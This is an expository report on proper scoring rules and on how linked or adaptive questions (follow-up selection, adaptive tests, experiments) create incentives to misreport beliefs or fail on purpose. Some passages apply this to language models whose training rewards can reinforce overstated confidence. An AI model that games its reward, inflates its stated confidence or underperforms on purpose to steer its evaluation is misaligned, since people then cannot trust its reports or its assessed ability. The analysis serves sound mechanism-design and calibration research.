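# Eliciting honest answers to linked questions with proper scoring rules

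## How a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, and what makes questions linked

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasters, economists use them to set payments for experimental subjects, and engineers use them to train machine-learning models. A scoring rule is proper if respondents can expect the highest score by stating the probability they actually believe. The asker can therefore reward honesty without knowing what the respondent believes, as long as the asker later learns whether the event occurred.

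The guarantee covers one question at a time, but many questions are linked. For example, an interviewer may choose a follow-up based on the first answer, or a language model may give an answer and then state its confidence in it. The report on one question then affects the score the respondent can get on another, so misstating a belief may raise the total expected score even if each question is scored with a proper rule.

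The idea began in meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the verification score than to predict the weather. He proposed a score for probability forecasts meant to remove the temptation, and tried it on ten real forecasts of rain. They scored 0.19, where lower is better. A forecaster who had said 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property in 1956. The statistician Leonard Savage made it part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971.

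### One question, one payment

Take a question whose answer will turn out to be yes or no. The respondent, a person or an AI system, holds a belief p that the answer is yes and states a report q, which may or may not equal p. The asker, who sets the question and the payment rule, waits for the outcome and pays S(q, 1) if it is yes and S(q, 0) if it is no. Before the outcome is known, the respondent can compare reports only by their expected score:

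p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report gives a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because lying neither raises nor lowers it, so the respondent has no reason to be honest. The zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome that the respondent called more likely occurs, is also proper but not strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

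Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in practice. The quadratic rule, Brier's rule turned from a penalty into a reward, pays

S(q, 1) = 1 − (1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = 1 − q²

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln q if the answer is yes and ln(1 − q) if it is no, so the highest possible score is zero. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score changes with q at the rate 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below the true belief p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score is highest at q = p.

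Suppose the belief is 0.7. The table gives the expected score of several reports under both rules and under a linear rule whose score is the probability placed on the outcome that occurred.

| Report | Quadratic, if yes | Quadratic, if no | Quadratic, expected | Logarithmic, expected | Linear, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | **0.79** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
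| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −∞ | **0.70** |

Moving the report from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 0.08 under the quadratic rule if the answer is yes and loses 0.32 if it is no. For someone who believes the probability of yes is 0.7, the move lowers the expected score by 0.04. The linear rule does not reward honesty, because the best report is always the most extreme one. Bickel shows this with an exam example in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*. A student who earns points in proportion to the probability she puts on the right option should put all of it on the option she thinks most likely.

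The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence far more than the quadratic rule does. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, derives all its scores from the logarithmic rule. According to its *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The site therefore restricts reports on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Payments under the quadratic rule always stay between 0 and 1, which is convenient for an asker with a budget.

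These formulas take different forms in the literature. Waghmare and Ziegel write scores as penalties to minimise, so their Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the report and y is the outcome. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. None of these differences affects the incentive to be honest. A proper rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome. In this report, scores are rewards, so higher is better.

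### Every proper rule is a menu of bets

Savage's result describes all proper rules, and it is easiest to understand through betting. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides on experimental economics, starts with three offers: $100 if the answer is yes, $100 if the answer is no, or a sure $75. A respondent who believes yes has a probability of 0.6 values them at $60, $40 and $75 and takes the sure $75. Only someone whose belief is above 0.75 prefers the bet on yes, and only someone whose belief is below 0.25 prefers the bet on no. The choice shows which of three bands the belief lies in. More bets make the bands narrower, and with a continuous range of bets the choice reveals the belief exactly. A scoring rule is a menu of this kind, and reporting q means choosing the bet that pays S(q, 1) if the answer is yes and S(q, 0) if it is no.

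The value of each bet, plotted against the belief p, is a straight line from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. A respondent who always takes the best bet for its belief gets the value on the highest line at that p. These highest values form a curve G, the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it bends upward like a bowl. The height G(p) is the honest expected score, which is what a truthful respondent with belief p expects to earn.

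The construction also runs backwards, which is what makes it useful to someone designing a payment. Start from any convex curve G on the interval from 0 to 1, draw the tangent at q, and pay the heights of its two ends:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) · G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q · G′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The resulting rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper if G has no straight stretches. Savage called his own version "figurative". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version that allows for curves with kinks and for rules, such as the logarithmic, whose payments can fall to minus infinity.

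For the quadratic rule G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and for the logarithmic rule G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). (Gneiting and Raftery's technical report prints the yes-or-no Brier curve as 2p(1 − p), which is not convex. By their own general formula it should carry a minus sign.)

The same picture shows the expected loss from misreporting. Substituting the two payments into the expected score gives G(q) + (p − q) · G′(q), which is the height, at the true belief p, of the tangent drawn at the report q. An honest report has an expected score equal to the height of the curve at p, which is never below the tangent because the curve is convex. The gap between the two heights is the expected loss. Under the quadratic rule, the gap is (p − q)². In the example, with a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, the tangent has a height of 0.91 at the report and a slope of 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is 0.75, compared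 with 0.79 on the curve. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0.154 in this example.

When the loss is a squared distance, misreporting by 0.2 costs 0.04, but misreporting by 0.02 costs only 0.0004. Small misreports cost very little under any smooth proper rule, because a curve stays close to its tangent near the point where they touch. An asker cannot do much about this without paying more. Healy shows that among rules with payments between 0 and 1, the quadratic rule has the strongest protection at its weakest point; every other rule has some belief at which its curve bends less than the quadratic rule's. So if misreporting brings an outside benefit that grows in proportion to the misreport, the best report is no longer the true one, and the larger the benefit, the further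 the best report moves from the truth.

### Why certainty pays

Under the quadratic rule, a truthful respondent expects a score of 0.75 when its belief is 0.5, 0.79 at 0.7, 0.91 at 0.9, and 1 when it is certain of either yes or no. The respondent is honest in every case, and it expects a lower score only because it is less sure. Given a choice between a question about a coin toss and a question about something it knows, it would choose the second and expect to score up to 0.25 more.

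The preference does no damage unless the respondent's reports influence which question comes next. In *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*, a 2017 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, Ling and Manek imagine an expert who will face one of two possible follow-ups. On a quadratic scale with a top score of 0, he expects 0 on the follow-up he is sure about and −0.5 on the other. That half-point difference gives him a reason to adjust his first answer to get the follow-up he is sure about.

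The claim that certain beliefs earn more holds for rules that treat yes and no alike, such as the quadratic and logarithmic rules, because a symmetric convex curve is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. Healy gives a strictly proper rule that treats yes and no differently, with G(p) = ½(1 + p²). Under this rule, a respondent certain of "no" expects 0.5, less than the 0.625 expected by a respondent with no idea. A respondent paid this way would prefer questions whose answer is surely yes.

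Under every proper rule, better information never lowers the expected score, on average over what the information might turn out to be. This follows from the convexity of G. For example, suppose a respondent at 0.5 is about to see evidence that will move the belief to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances. The evidence raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.91 under the quadratic rule, and from 0.625 to 0.705 under Healy's lopsided rule. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, build on this with an expert who must predict a biased coin and may pay for practice flips beforehand. Under any strictly proper rule, each extra flip raises the expected reward, before subtracting its cost. The number of flips the expert buys depends on the shape of G, so two rules that are equally good at eliciting honest reports can lead the expert to gather quite different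 amounts of information.

### Paid workers and trained models

The respondent may be a worker who receives money or a language model whose training reward is the score. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the word "incentive" means something different in each. Frongillo and Waggoner point out in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that a proper scoring rule and a loss function in machine learning are the same object, apart from the sign.

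A worker learns how the payment works and decides what to say. Brier thought a little experience with his score would teach a forecaster to stop giving only probabilities of zero and one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a report and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring reports more likely. The model doesn't have to understand the rule or care about the score. Saying that a payment rule gives a model an incentive to overstate its confidence means that overstated reports score higher on average during training, so training reinforces them. The finished model may not have a high score as its goal, or any goal at all.

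A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review lets us interpret "belief" without any psychology. A rule is proper exactly when, across many inputs, the best average score goes to the system that reports the actual probability of the outcome given each input. A proper reward thus favours a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to cases of which 70% turn out to be yes, so far as the model can tell those cases from others. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question. If it doesn't, the choice of rule matters, because Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules all rank the perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data.

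### What the guarantee assumes

Properness is a statement about one formula and one maximisation, and four assumptions connect it to an actual respondent.

The asker has to observe the outcome and score the report in the same way whichever outcome occurs. Metaculus uses the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" to show how easily this requirement can be violated. The question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. The site averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question. If the average stopped on the day of the landing, a forecaster could gain by reporting close to 100% in the early years and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore counts the days after a landing as zeros, which fixes the weight of each day in advance.

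The respondent must care only about the expected score. People who dislike risk do not, because they will give up some expected money for a steadier payment, and neither do people with other aims. Bickel notes that students want several things from a course, including to learn the material, but assumes for the analysis that they maximise total points. For a model, the matching condition is that the reward consists only of the score. If it also includes a bonus for answers that human raters like, training optimises for the sum of the two.

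The derivation assumes that the report does not affect the event, because it holds the belief p fixed while the report q varies. If a published warning of a bank run sends depositors to the bank, the respondent's choice of report also changes the probability of a run.

Finally, the score must be the only thing the respondent can gain or lose by changing the report. Suppose that reporting q also brings an expected benefit B(q) from some other source. The respondent then maximises the expected score plus B(q), but the scoring rule guarantees only that honesty maximises the expected score. If B is the same for every report, honesty is still the best choice. If B rises or falls with q near the true belief, the small lies described above become worthwhile, because they barely lower the expected score.

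### Six ways in which questions become linked

Asking many questions does not by itself create a reason to lie. Suppose the asker fixes the list beforehand and pays the sum of separate proper scores, which is called an additive payment. The expected total is then the sum of the expected scores. Each report affects only its own score, so honesty is best on every question, even when the outcomes are correlated.

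Questions are linked when the answer to one changes what the respondent can earn on another, or elsewhere. This can happen in six ways:

- The report picks the next question, as in Ling and Manek's example, where an expert's forecast of whether one stock exchange will beat another sets the odds of which pair of shares he must forecast next.
- The answer fixes what the confidence is about, so that a respondent who must state the probability of its own answer being right chooses, by answering, the event on which the asker will score it.
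- The report wins selection, because the asker hires, keeps or follows whichever respondent looks best.
- The report drives a decision or an event, and so changes what happens or which outcomes the asker ever gets to see.
- The score depends on other respondents, typically because nobody can check the truth and the asker compares reports with one another instead, a method known as peer prediction.
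- The asker pays for several questions together, by some formula other than a plain sum.

Linking questions can give forecasters a reason to answer dishonestly, and the harm ranges from negligible to serious. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's share of the prize money grows with the square of their summed score. Metaculus acknowledges that someone whose total is close to zero might win a tiny amount by exaggerating, but advises forecasters to ignore this. The problem is worse in winner-take-all contests, because only first place wins a prize. Frongillo and Waggoner describe a line of research on mechanisms that fix it.

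Scoring questions together can even strengthen the incentive to make an effort. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, consider students who review each other's work by predicting the marks the teacher will give on each of n criteria. Suppose a student who makes an effort learns each mark with probability 1/n. If the teacher adds up separate scores for the criteria and keeps the total within a fixed range, the reward for effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the student may instead choose the one criterion the teacher will score her on, the reward for effort stays roughly constant as n grows, and honest reporting is still her best policy.

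## Why a respondent lies when its answer selects the next question

An asker who chooses each question based on the last answer can reach the useful questions sooner. But a respondent who knows how the asker chooses can lie to get a question it expects to score well on. Ling and Manek derive this result for proper scoring rules. Their course report was not peer reviewed, and one of its numerical claims is far off, as shown below, but the central derivation is short and correct.

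### The size of the lie

The first question has n possible answers. The respondent holds a belief p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and states a report q = (q₁, …, qₙ). The asker then asks one of n follow-up questions, choosing follow-up i with probability qᵢ. In Ling and Manek's stock-market example, a respondent who reports a 70% chance that the first exchange wins has a 70% chance of being asked about the first pair of shares and a 30% chance of being asked about the second. The respondent knows this procedure. Once the outcomes are known, the asker scores each answer with a quadratic rule and pays the respondent the sum.

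Their quadratic rule is the negative of Brier's original score. On a yes-or-no question, a truthful respondent therefore expects a score of 0 if it is certain of the answer and −0.5 if it thinks yes and no are equally likely.

By the time the follow-up arrives, the first report is fixed and so is its score for each outcome. The second report affects only the second score, which is proper, so the respondent answers the follow-up honestly. Write xᵢ for its honest expected score on follow-up i. When it chooses the first report, its expected total is

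G(p) − Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σ qᵢxᵢ

The first term is the honest expected score on the first question, the second is the loss from misreporting, and the third is what the respondent expects from the follow-up. Raising qᵢ slightly changes the total at the rate 2(pᵢ − qᵢ) + xᵢ. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the respondent can raise one only by lowering another, and at the best report this rate is the same for every option. Averaging over the options shows that the common rate is x̄, the mean of the xᵢ, because the p's and the q's have the same sum. Hence

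qᵢ = pᵢ + (xᵢ − x̄)/2

The respondent overstates the probability of any answer that leads to a follow-up on which it expects an above-average score. It reports honestly only if it expects the same score on every follow-up.

Suppose the respondent gives the first option a probability of 0.6, is certain about its follow-up, and has no idea about the other option's follow-up. Then x = (0, −0.5), its mean is −0.25, and the best report is 0.6 + 0.25/2 = 0.725.

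| Report on first option | Expected score, first question | Expected score, follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 (honest) | −0.480 | −0.200 | −0.680 |
| 0.725 | −0.511 | −0.138 | **−0.649** |
| 0.850 | −0.605 | −0.075 | −0.680 |
| 1.000 | −0.800 | 0.000 | −0.800 |

The lie costs 0.031 on the first question and gains 0.063 on the follow-up. Any report between 0.6 and 0.85 beats honesty.

Each score rewards honesty on its own. Ling and Manek prove that a sum can reward honesty throughout only if each follow-up has a strictly proper score, and here each one does. Adding the scores creates the problem, because q then affects the total both through its own score and through the odds of each follow-up. The follow-up thus acts like an outside benefit that rises with the report, which makes some small lie worthwhile. Switching to the logarithmic rule for both questions doesn't help, since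 the best report with the same beliefs becomes 0.735.

The asker can't reliably subtract the distortion afterwards, because that requires knowing x, which depends on how sure the respondent is about each follow-up. The honest second answer shows how sure the respondent is only about the follow-up the asker used. A report of 0.725 could come from the respondent above, from one who believes 0.725 and has no preference between the follow-ups, or from one who believes 0.85 and prefers the second. Near the ends of the scale, even knowing x may not be enough to recover the belief. With x = (0, −0.5), everyone whose belief is 0.875 or higher reports 1.

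The distortion also depends on how the asker selects the next question. Ling and Manek allow the report to only partly determine the odds of each follow-up. If the asker uses the report half the time and a fair coin the other half, the lie in the example shrinks from 0.125 to 0.0625, but the asker chooses more follow-ups blindly.

A cut-off gives the respondent a much stronger incentive to lie. Suppose the asker uses the first follow-up if q₁ is at least 0.5, and the second otherwise. A respondent whose belief is below 0.5 then gains half a point on the follow-up by reporting 0.5. With a belief of 0.1, it expects −0.68 from honesty and −0.50 from reporting 0.5, so it overstates its belief by 0.4. With these follow-ups, the only respondent below the cut-off with nothing to gain from lying is one certain that the first option is false.

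### Paying more for the first question

Ling and Manek's first remedy is to multiply the score on the first question by a factor α. The penalty for lying is then α times as large while the gain is unchanged, so the distortion falls to (xᵢ − x̄)/(2α).

The asker does not know x but can work out the worst case. With n options, an honest expected score under this rule lies between −(n − 1)/n, for a respondent with no idea, and 0. The distortion is largest when one follow-up sits at the bottom of that range and all the others at the top, which gives

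(n − 1)² / (2n²α)

This is always below 1/(2α), the general bound that Ling and Manek state. For two options it is 1/(8α). The example above is the worst case for two options, since its lie of 0.125 equals 1/8.

They then write that holding the error to 5% takes an α of about 100. By their own bound, α = 10 is enough, because 1/(2α) is then 0.05. With two options, as in their example, the bound is 1/(8α), so α = 2.5 is enough. An α of 100 would hold the error to 0.5% in general and to 0.125% with two options.

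The mistake matters because it compounds along a chain of questions. If the last question is worth one cent and each earlier question is worth α times the next, a chain of four costs:

| Factor α | Fourth question | Third | Second | First | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Ling and Manek) | $0.01 | $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,101 |
| 10 (general bound) | $0.01 | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $11.11 |
| 2.5 (two options) | $0.01 | $0.025 | $0.0625 | $0.156 | $0.25 |

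These totals are slightly too low, because the first report affects the scores on all three later questions, not just the second. To keep every error within 5%, each question must be worth α times all the later ones combined. The totals then come to $13.31 under the general bound and 43 cents with two options. Ling and Manek conclude from the $10,000 figure that scaling is unsuitable for chains of more than two questions. At $13 it looks usable for short chains, but they are right that the cost grows exponentially. Ten questions would cost about $23.6 million under the general bound and $788 with two options.

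All of this assumes that the asker draws the follow-up at random, using the reported probabilities. With the cut-off described above, a respondent whose belief is a distance d below 0.5 loses 2αd² by lying to reach the cut-off and gains 0.5, so lies of up to 1/(2√α) are worthwhile. Limiting them to 5 percentage points takes an α of 100. As α grows, the error falls much more slowly than with a random draw, because reaching the cut-off brings the whole benefit at once.

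Ling and Manek see two practical advantages in scaling. Workers can understand it, and a respondent who has lied on the first question still does best to answer the second honestly. Apart from cost, the drawback is that later questions pay so little. On a one-cent question, misreporting by 0.2 costs the respondent less than a tenth of a cent, which may be too little to make them answer carefully. Scaling also only makes the lie smaller, whereas payment rules that do not simply add the scores can remove the reason to lie.

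### The same trick in economics experiments

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, found the problem independently in laboratory economics. Experimenters usually tell subjects how the experiment works and pay them for one of their choices, picked at random. When the questions are fixed in advance, this gives subjects a good reason to choose what they prefer every time. That incentive can fail when the experimenter saves time by adapting the questions to earlier answers.

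One example is a pair of bets. A subject first chooses between $1 if event A happens and $1 if event B happens. The experimenter then makes the chosen side less attractive to find out how strongly the subject believes in it. Someone who picks B is next offered $1.50 on A or $0.75 on B, while someone who picks A is offered $0.75 on A or $1.50 on B. A subject who thinks B has a 70% chance and cares only about expected money would expect 61 cents from choosing B both times, but 67.5 cents from pretending to favour A and then taking the $1.50 bet on B.

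Searching by halves has the same weakness. Suppose the experimenter wants to find the sure payment a subject would accept in place of a lottery, and the true answer is $3. The possible offers run from $1 to $7, and the search starts at $4. An honest subject takes $4, declines $2, and takes $3, for an average value of $3.33. A subject who acts as if the lottery were worth $5 declines $4, takes $6, and takes $5. This raises the average to $4.67, even though declining $4 meant keeping a lottery worth only $3.

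The experimenter can sometimes recover the true value despite such lies. In a simpler design, the experimenter raises the sure payment step by step and stops when the subject accepts. Subjects hold out too long, but Echenique and Prasad give conditions under which subjects who value the lottery more hold out longer, so the experimenter can infer the true value from the stopping point. This works because a single unknown number determines both the subject's preferences and the lie. In Ling and Manek's model, however, the belief about the first question and the certainty about the follow-ups can vary separately.

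Working backwards also has a drawback. For a list of n possible payments, the conditions in the proof imply that the chance of paying out the accepted amount must fall by a factor of more than 2n with every step, or more than 20 if there are ten payments. After a few steps, the subject has almost no chance of receiving the amount he accepted, so he has little reason to think about when to accept it.

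### Failing on purpose in adaptive tests

Examinees in an adaptive test state no probabilities, but their answers still select the next question, because the computer gives harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. According to ACT (2018), the American testing organisation, Howard Wainer pointed out in 1993 how examinees might exploit this if the test lets them go back and change their answers. They could answer everything wrongly, collect a set of easy questions, and then correct them all. ACT also describes a trick from 1996 that needs no deliberate mistakes. An examinee infers from the difficulty of the next question whether the last answer was right, and changes it if it seems wrong.

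*Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (1999) tested Wainer's strategy with simulations and data from live tests, and found that it raised the estimate of ability in some cases and lowered it in others. A likely reason is that these tests account for question difficulty when estimating ability. An examinee who gets only easy questions has few chances to demonstrate high ability, and a single wrong answer counts heavily against them.

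A respondent may fail on purpose to influence which questions come next, even if it can't correct its answers later. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) gives the example of a job candidate who feigns ignorance of a topic because he fears the questions that would follow. In the paper's model, an asker has a fixed number of rounds and a set of tasks. Each type of respondent has its own probability of succeeding at each task if it tries, and only the respondent knows its type. The respondent can deliberately lower that probability, even to zero, and neither trying nor failing directly affects its payoff. The asker announces in advance which task will follow each result and which records of results will pass. The respondent wants only to pass, and the asker wants to pass the qualified types and fail the rest.

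One of their examples has three rounds, three types of candidate and two tasks, which I call A and B.

| Candidate | Share of candidates | Succeeds at A | Succeeds at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (qualified) | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Decent (qualified) | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Weak (unqualified) | 40% | 10% | 1% |

If everyone tried their best, the asker should start with task A and keep assigning it as long as the candidate succeeds. A single failure at A proves the candidate is not strong. The asker should then switch to B, which better separates decent candidates from weak ones, and pass anyone who succeeds at it.

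A decent candidate who succeeds in the first round has a 16% chance of passing from there: 4% from succeeding at A twice more, and 12% from failing at A and then succeeding at B in the last round. If he fails in the first round, he gets two attempts at B and passes with a probability of 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%. Trying his best throughout would give him a 25.4% chance, so he fails the first task on purpose. Here the deception helps the asker, who wants decent candidates to pass, but Deb and Stewart also give examples where it does harm.

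Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the problem disappears. The first, which they call group monotonicity, is that every qualified type is at least as likely as every unqualified type to succeed at every task. The second is that one task is more informative than all the others. Write θᵢ(A) for the probability that type i succeeds at A when it tries. Given group monotonicity, A is more informative than B if, for every qualified type i and unqualified type j,

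θᵢ(A)/θⱼ(A) ≥ θᵢ(B)/θⱼ(B) and (1 − θⱼ(A))/(1 − θᵢ(A)) ≥ (1 − θⱼ(B))/(1 − θᵢ(B))

In words, success at A is at least as strong a sign that the respondent is qualified as success at the other task, and failure at A is at least as strong a sign that it is not. The theorem shows that when both conditions hold, no test, even an adaptive one, is better for the asker than assigning the most informative task in every round and passing everyone whose number of successes exceeds a cut-off. Respondents then have no reason to fail on purpose, because failure never brings an easier task and only lowers their number of successes.

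The example with the decent candidate satisfies group monotonicity but has no most informative task, because failure is more informative at A than at B, while success is more informative at B. With only one qualified and one unqualified type, group monotonicity alone makes trying hard optimal in the asker's best test.

Without group monotonicity, the most informative task can be useless. Deb and Stewart give a one-round example. Two qualified types, making up 30% and 20% of candidates, succeed at a task with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and the unqualified 50% succeed with a probability of 0.4. If everyone tries, 19% of all candidates are qualified and succeed, and 20% are unqualified and succeed. A candidate who succeeds is therefore slightly more likely to be unqualified, and the asker should pass those who fail. But once the asker announces this, everyone fails on purpose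 and the result carries no information. A noisier task, at which the three types succeed with probabilities of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, is better for the asker. A candidate who succeeds at it is slightly more likely to be qualified, so the asker can pass those who succeed, and everyone tries.

The theorem also assumes that the same tasks are available in every round. In another of their examples, each round has only one possible task, and everyone can succeed at the first. One qualified type is sure to succeed at the second task and the other at the third, while the unqualified type has an even chance at each. If the asker passes anyone who succeeds at either of the last two tasks, an unqualified candidate passes 75% of the time. The asker does better by letting candidates use the first task to signal which later task they will try to succeed at. Those who succeed at the first task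 must then succeed at the second and fail the third, while those who fail the first must fail the second and succeed at the third. Both qualified types can still pass for certain by failing on purpose where the rule requires it, but the unqualified candidate's chance drops to 50%.

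## Payment rules that make a chain of questions honest

When the first report selects the follow-up, an additive payment gives the respondent a reason to lie, and paying more for the first question only makes the lie smaller. Ling and Manek also look for rules under which the lie disappears. They call such a rule jointly strictly proper. For a chain of two questions, it has to meet two conditions:

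- The respondent's best first report is its true belief, even if it plans to answer the follow-up in whatever way pays most.
- After an honest first report, its best answer to any follow-up the asker may pick is also its true belief.

The second condition does not cover respondents who lied on the first question. A jointly proper rule can give someone who has lied once an incentive to lie again, and the rule that Ling and Manek propose does so.

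### Multiplying the scores

Their multiplicative quadratic rule doesn't pay for the two questions separately. As before, the asker picks follow-up i with probability qᵢ. The answer to the follow-up gets a score s from any strictly proper rule whose scores are never negative, such as the quadratic rule with scores between 0 and 1. For both questions together, the asker pays

(2 − qᵢ)(1 + s) if option i occurs

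−qᵢ(1 + s) if it does not

Suppose for now that the respondent answers every follow-up honestly. Write sᵢ for its honest expected score on follow-up i, and mᵢ for 1 + sᵢ. Once the asker has picked follow-up i, the respondent expects

mᵢ[pᵢ(2 − qᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)qᵢ] = mᵢ(2pᵢ − qᵢ)

The asker picks this follow-up with probability qᵢ, so before the draw the respondent expects

Σ mᵢqᵢ(2pᵢ − qᵢ) = Σ mᵢ[pᵢ² − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]

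Completing the square gives the right-hand side. Because every mᵢ is at least 1, any difference between q and p lowers the total, so q = p is the best report.

The respondent's knowledge about the follow-ups affects only the weights mᵢ. If it is sure about one follow-up, misreporting that option lowers its expected payment more, but its best report doesn't change. Robert Winkler's 1994 asymmetric quadratic rule has this property because it stays proper whatever positive weights the asker puts on the options. Ling and Manek noticed that the weights can be the respondent's own expected earnings. The asker doesn't need to know these weights, because the payment uses only the score on the one follow-up the asker chose.

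An additive payment led the respondent who gives the first option a probability of 0.6, is certain about its follow-up and has no idea about the other follow-up to report 0.725. Here the respondent's weights are 2 and 1.75, so an honest report of 0.6 earns 2 × 0.36 + 1.75 × 0.16 = 1.00, while a report of 0.725 earns 0.94.

The respondent might still hope to gain by combining two lies. After the asker has picked follow-up i, the expected payment is (2pᵢ − qᵢ) × (1 + the expected follow-up score). If qᵢ is above 2pᵢ, the first factor is negative, so the respondent does best by scoring as low as possible on the follow-up. Someone who believes an option has a 10% chance but reports 30% expects a payment of −0.2 with a perfect answer to the follow-up and −0.1 with the worst possible one.

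Ling and Manek prove that the double lie can't raise the expected payment by dividing the possible reports into regions and showing that the expected payment falls along every straight line leading away from p. A shorter proof treats each option separately. If qᵢ is at least 2pᵢ, option i adds zero or less to the expected payment, however the respondent answers the follow-up. If qᵢ is below 2pᵢ, option i adds at most mᵢpᵢ², a maximum reached only when qᵢ = pᵢ. An honest respondent gets mᵢpᵢ² from every option, so no combination of lies has a higher expected payment than honesty.

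They call the margin before the follow-up incentive reverses "ample", and for likely options it is. But for an option with a 2% chance, a report of 5% is already enough to make a bad answer pay better, and people round their probabilities by that much without meaning to deceive.

The follow-up incentive is also weak for unlikely options when the respondent has been honest, because with qᵢ = pᵢ the follow-up score is multiplied by pᵢ. Misreporting by 0.2 on the follow-up then lowers the expected score by 0.036 if the option had a 90% chance, but by only 0.002 if it had a 5% chance. The asker might want careful answers to those rare follow-ups in particular.

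A respondent can owe up to 2 points under this rule, but the asker can prevent negative payments by adding 2 to each one. If the asker doesn't pick follow-ups according to the reported probabilities, Ling and Manek multiply the payment by qᵢ/Pr(i|q), where Pr(i|q) is the chance of picking follow-up i after report q. This works for any selection method that gives every follow-up a positive chance, so it doesn't cover a strict cut-off.

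### When the two outcomes are correlated

The proof assumes that the follow-up score is independent of which option occurs. Ling and Manek build this assumption into their definition, which draws the two outcomes from separate distributions, but they don't discuss it. It will often be false in practice, because askers tend to choose follow-ups that are related to the first question. In their own example, the same news could determine both whether one stock exchange beats another and whether Amazon beats Google.

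The calculation below was derived for this report, not taken from a published source. Under the multiplicative rule, a high follow-up score raises the payment if option i occurs and lowers it if it doesn't. If the outcomes are correlated, the respondent can choose an answer that tends to score well when option i occurs and badly when it doesn't.

Let r₁ be the probability of the follow-up event if option i occurs, and r₀ its probability if option i does not. The honest follow-up report is the average of the two:

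pᵢr₁ + (1 − pᵢ)r₀

After an honest first report, the payment puts a weight of 2 − pᵢ on the follow-up score in the first case and −(1 − pᵢ) in the second, apart from a common factor of pᵢ. These weights add up to 1. The respondent therefore answers as if its belief were

(2 − pᵢ)r₁ − (1 − pᵢ)r₀

or gives the nearest possible report if this number is below 0 or above 1. The difference from the honest report is 2(1 − pᵢ)(r₁ − r₀).

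Suppose pᵢ is 0.5, and the follow-up event has an 80% chance if option i occurs and a 40% chance otherwise. The honest report is 0.6, but the report that maximizes the expected payment is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. If the follow-up is scored with the quadratic rule, a respondent who reports 0.6 expects a payment of 0.92, and one who reports 1.0 expects 1.00.

The first report shifts too. If the other follow-up is unrelated to the first question and the respondent has no idea about it, the best first report is 0.53 instead of 0.5. The follow-up report shifts more, even when the correlation is weak. If learning the first outcome would move the follow-up probability by 10 percentage points, the respondent misreports the follow-up by 10 points when pᵢ is 0.5 and by 18 when pᵢ is 0.1.

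### Dividing by the chance of being asked

A simpler rule avoids this problem. The asker pays a strictly proper score S(q, a) for the first question, where a is the outcome. It then adds the follow-up score divided by πᵢ(q), the probability of picking that follow-up after the report q:

S(q, a) + s/πᵢ(q)

This is inverse-probability weighting. Its use here is again this report's own derivation, not a published finding. But decision rules that weight by the probability of an action use the same division, and Ling and Manek's correction factor has the same probability in its denominator.

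The respondent expects to collect sᵢ/πᵢ(q) with probability πᵢ(q), so the expected follow-up payment is

Σ πᵢ(q) · sᵢ/πᵢ(q) = Σ sᵢ

The report q cancels out of the expected follow-up payment, so it affects only the expected first score. That score is proper, so the respondent does best by reporting honestly. In the example, a perfect answer to the first option's follow-up pays 1.67 after a report of 0.6. Reporting 0.725 makes the respondent more likely to get this follow-up, but a perfect answer then pays only 1.38. The expected payment from this follow-up is 1 in both cases.

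The table gives the same respondent's expected total under three payment rules. Wherever a rule needs a separate score, that score is quadratic and lies between 0 and 1.

| Report on first option | Additive | Multiplicative quadratic | Inverse-probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
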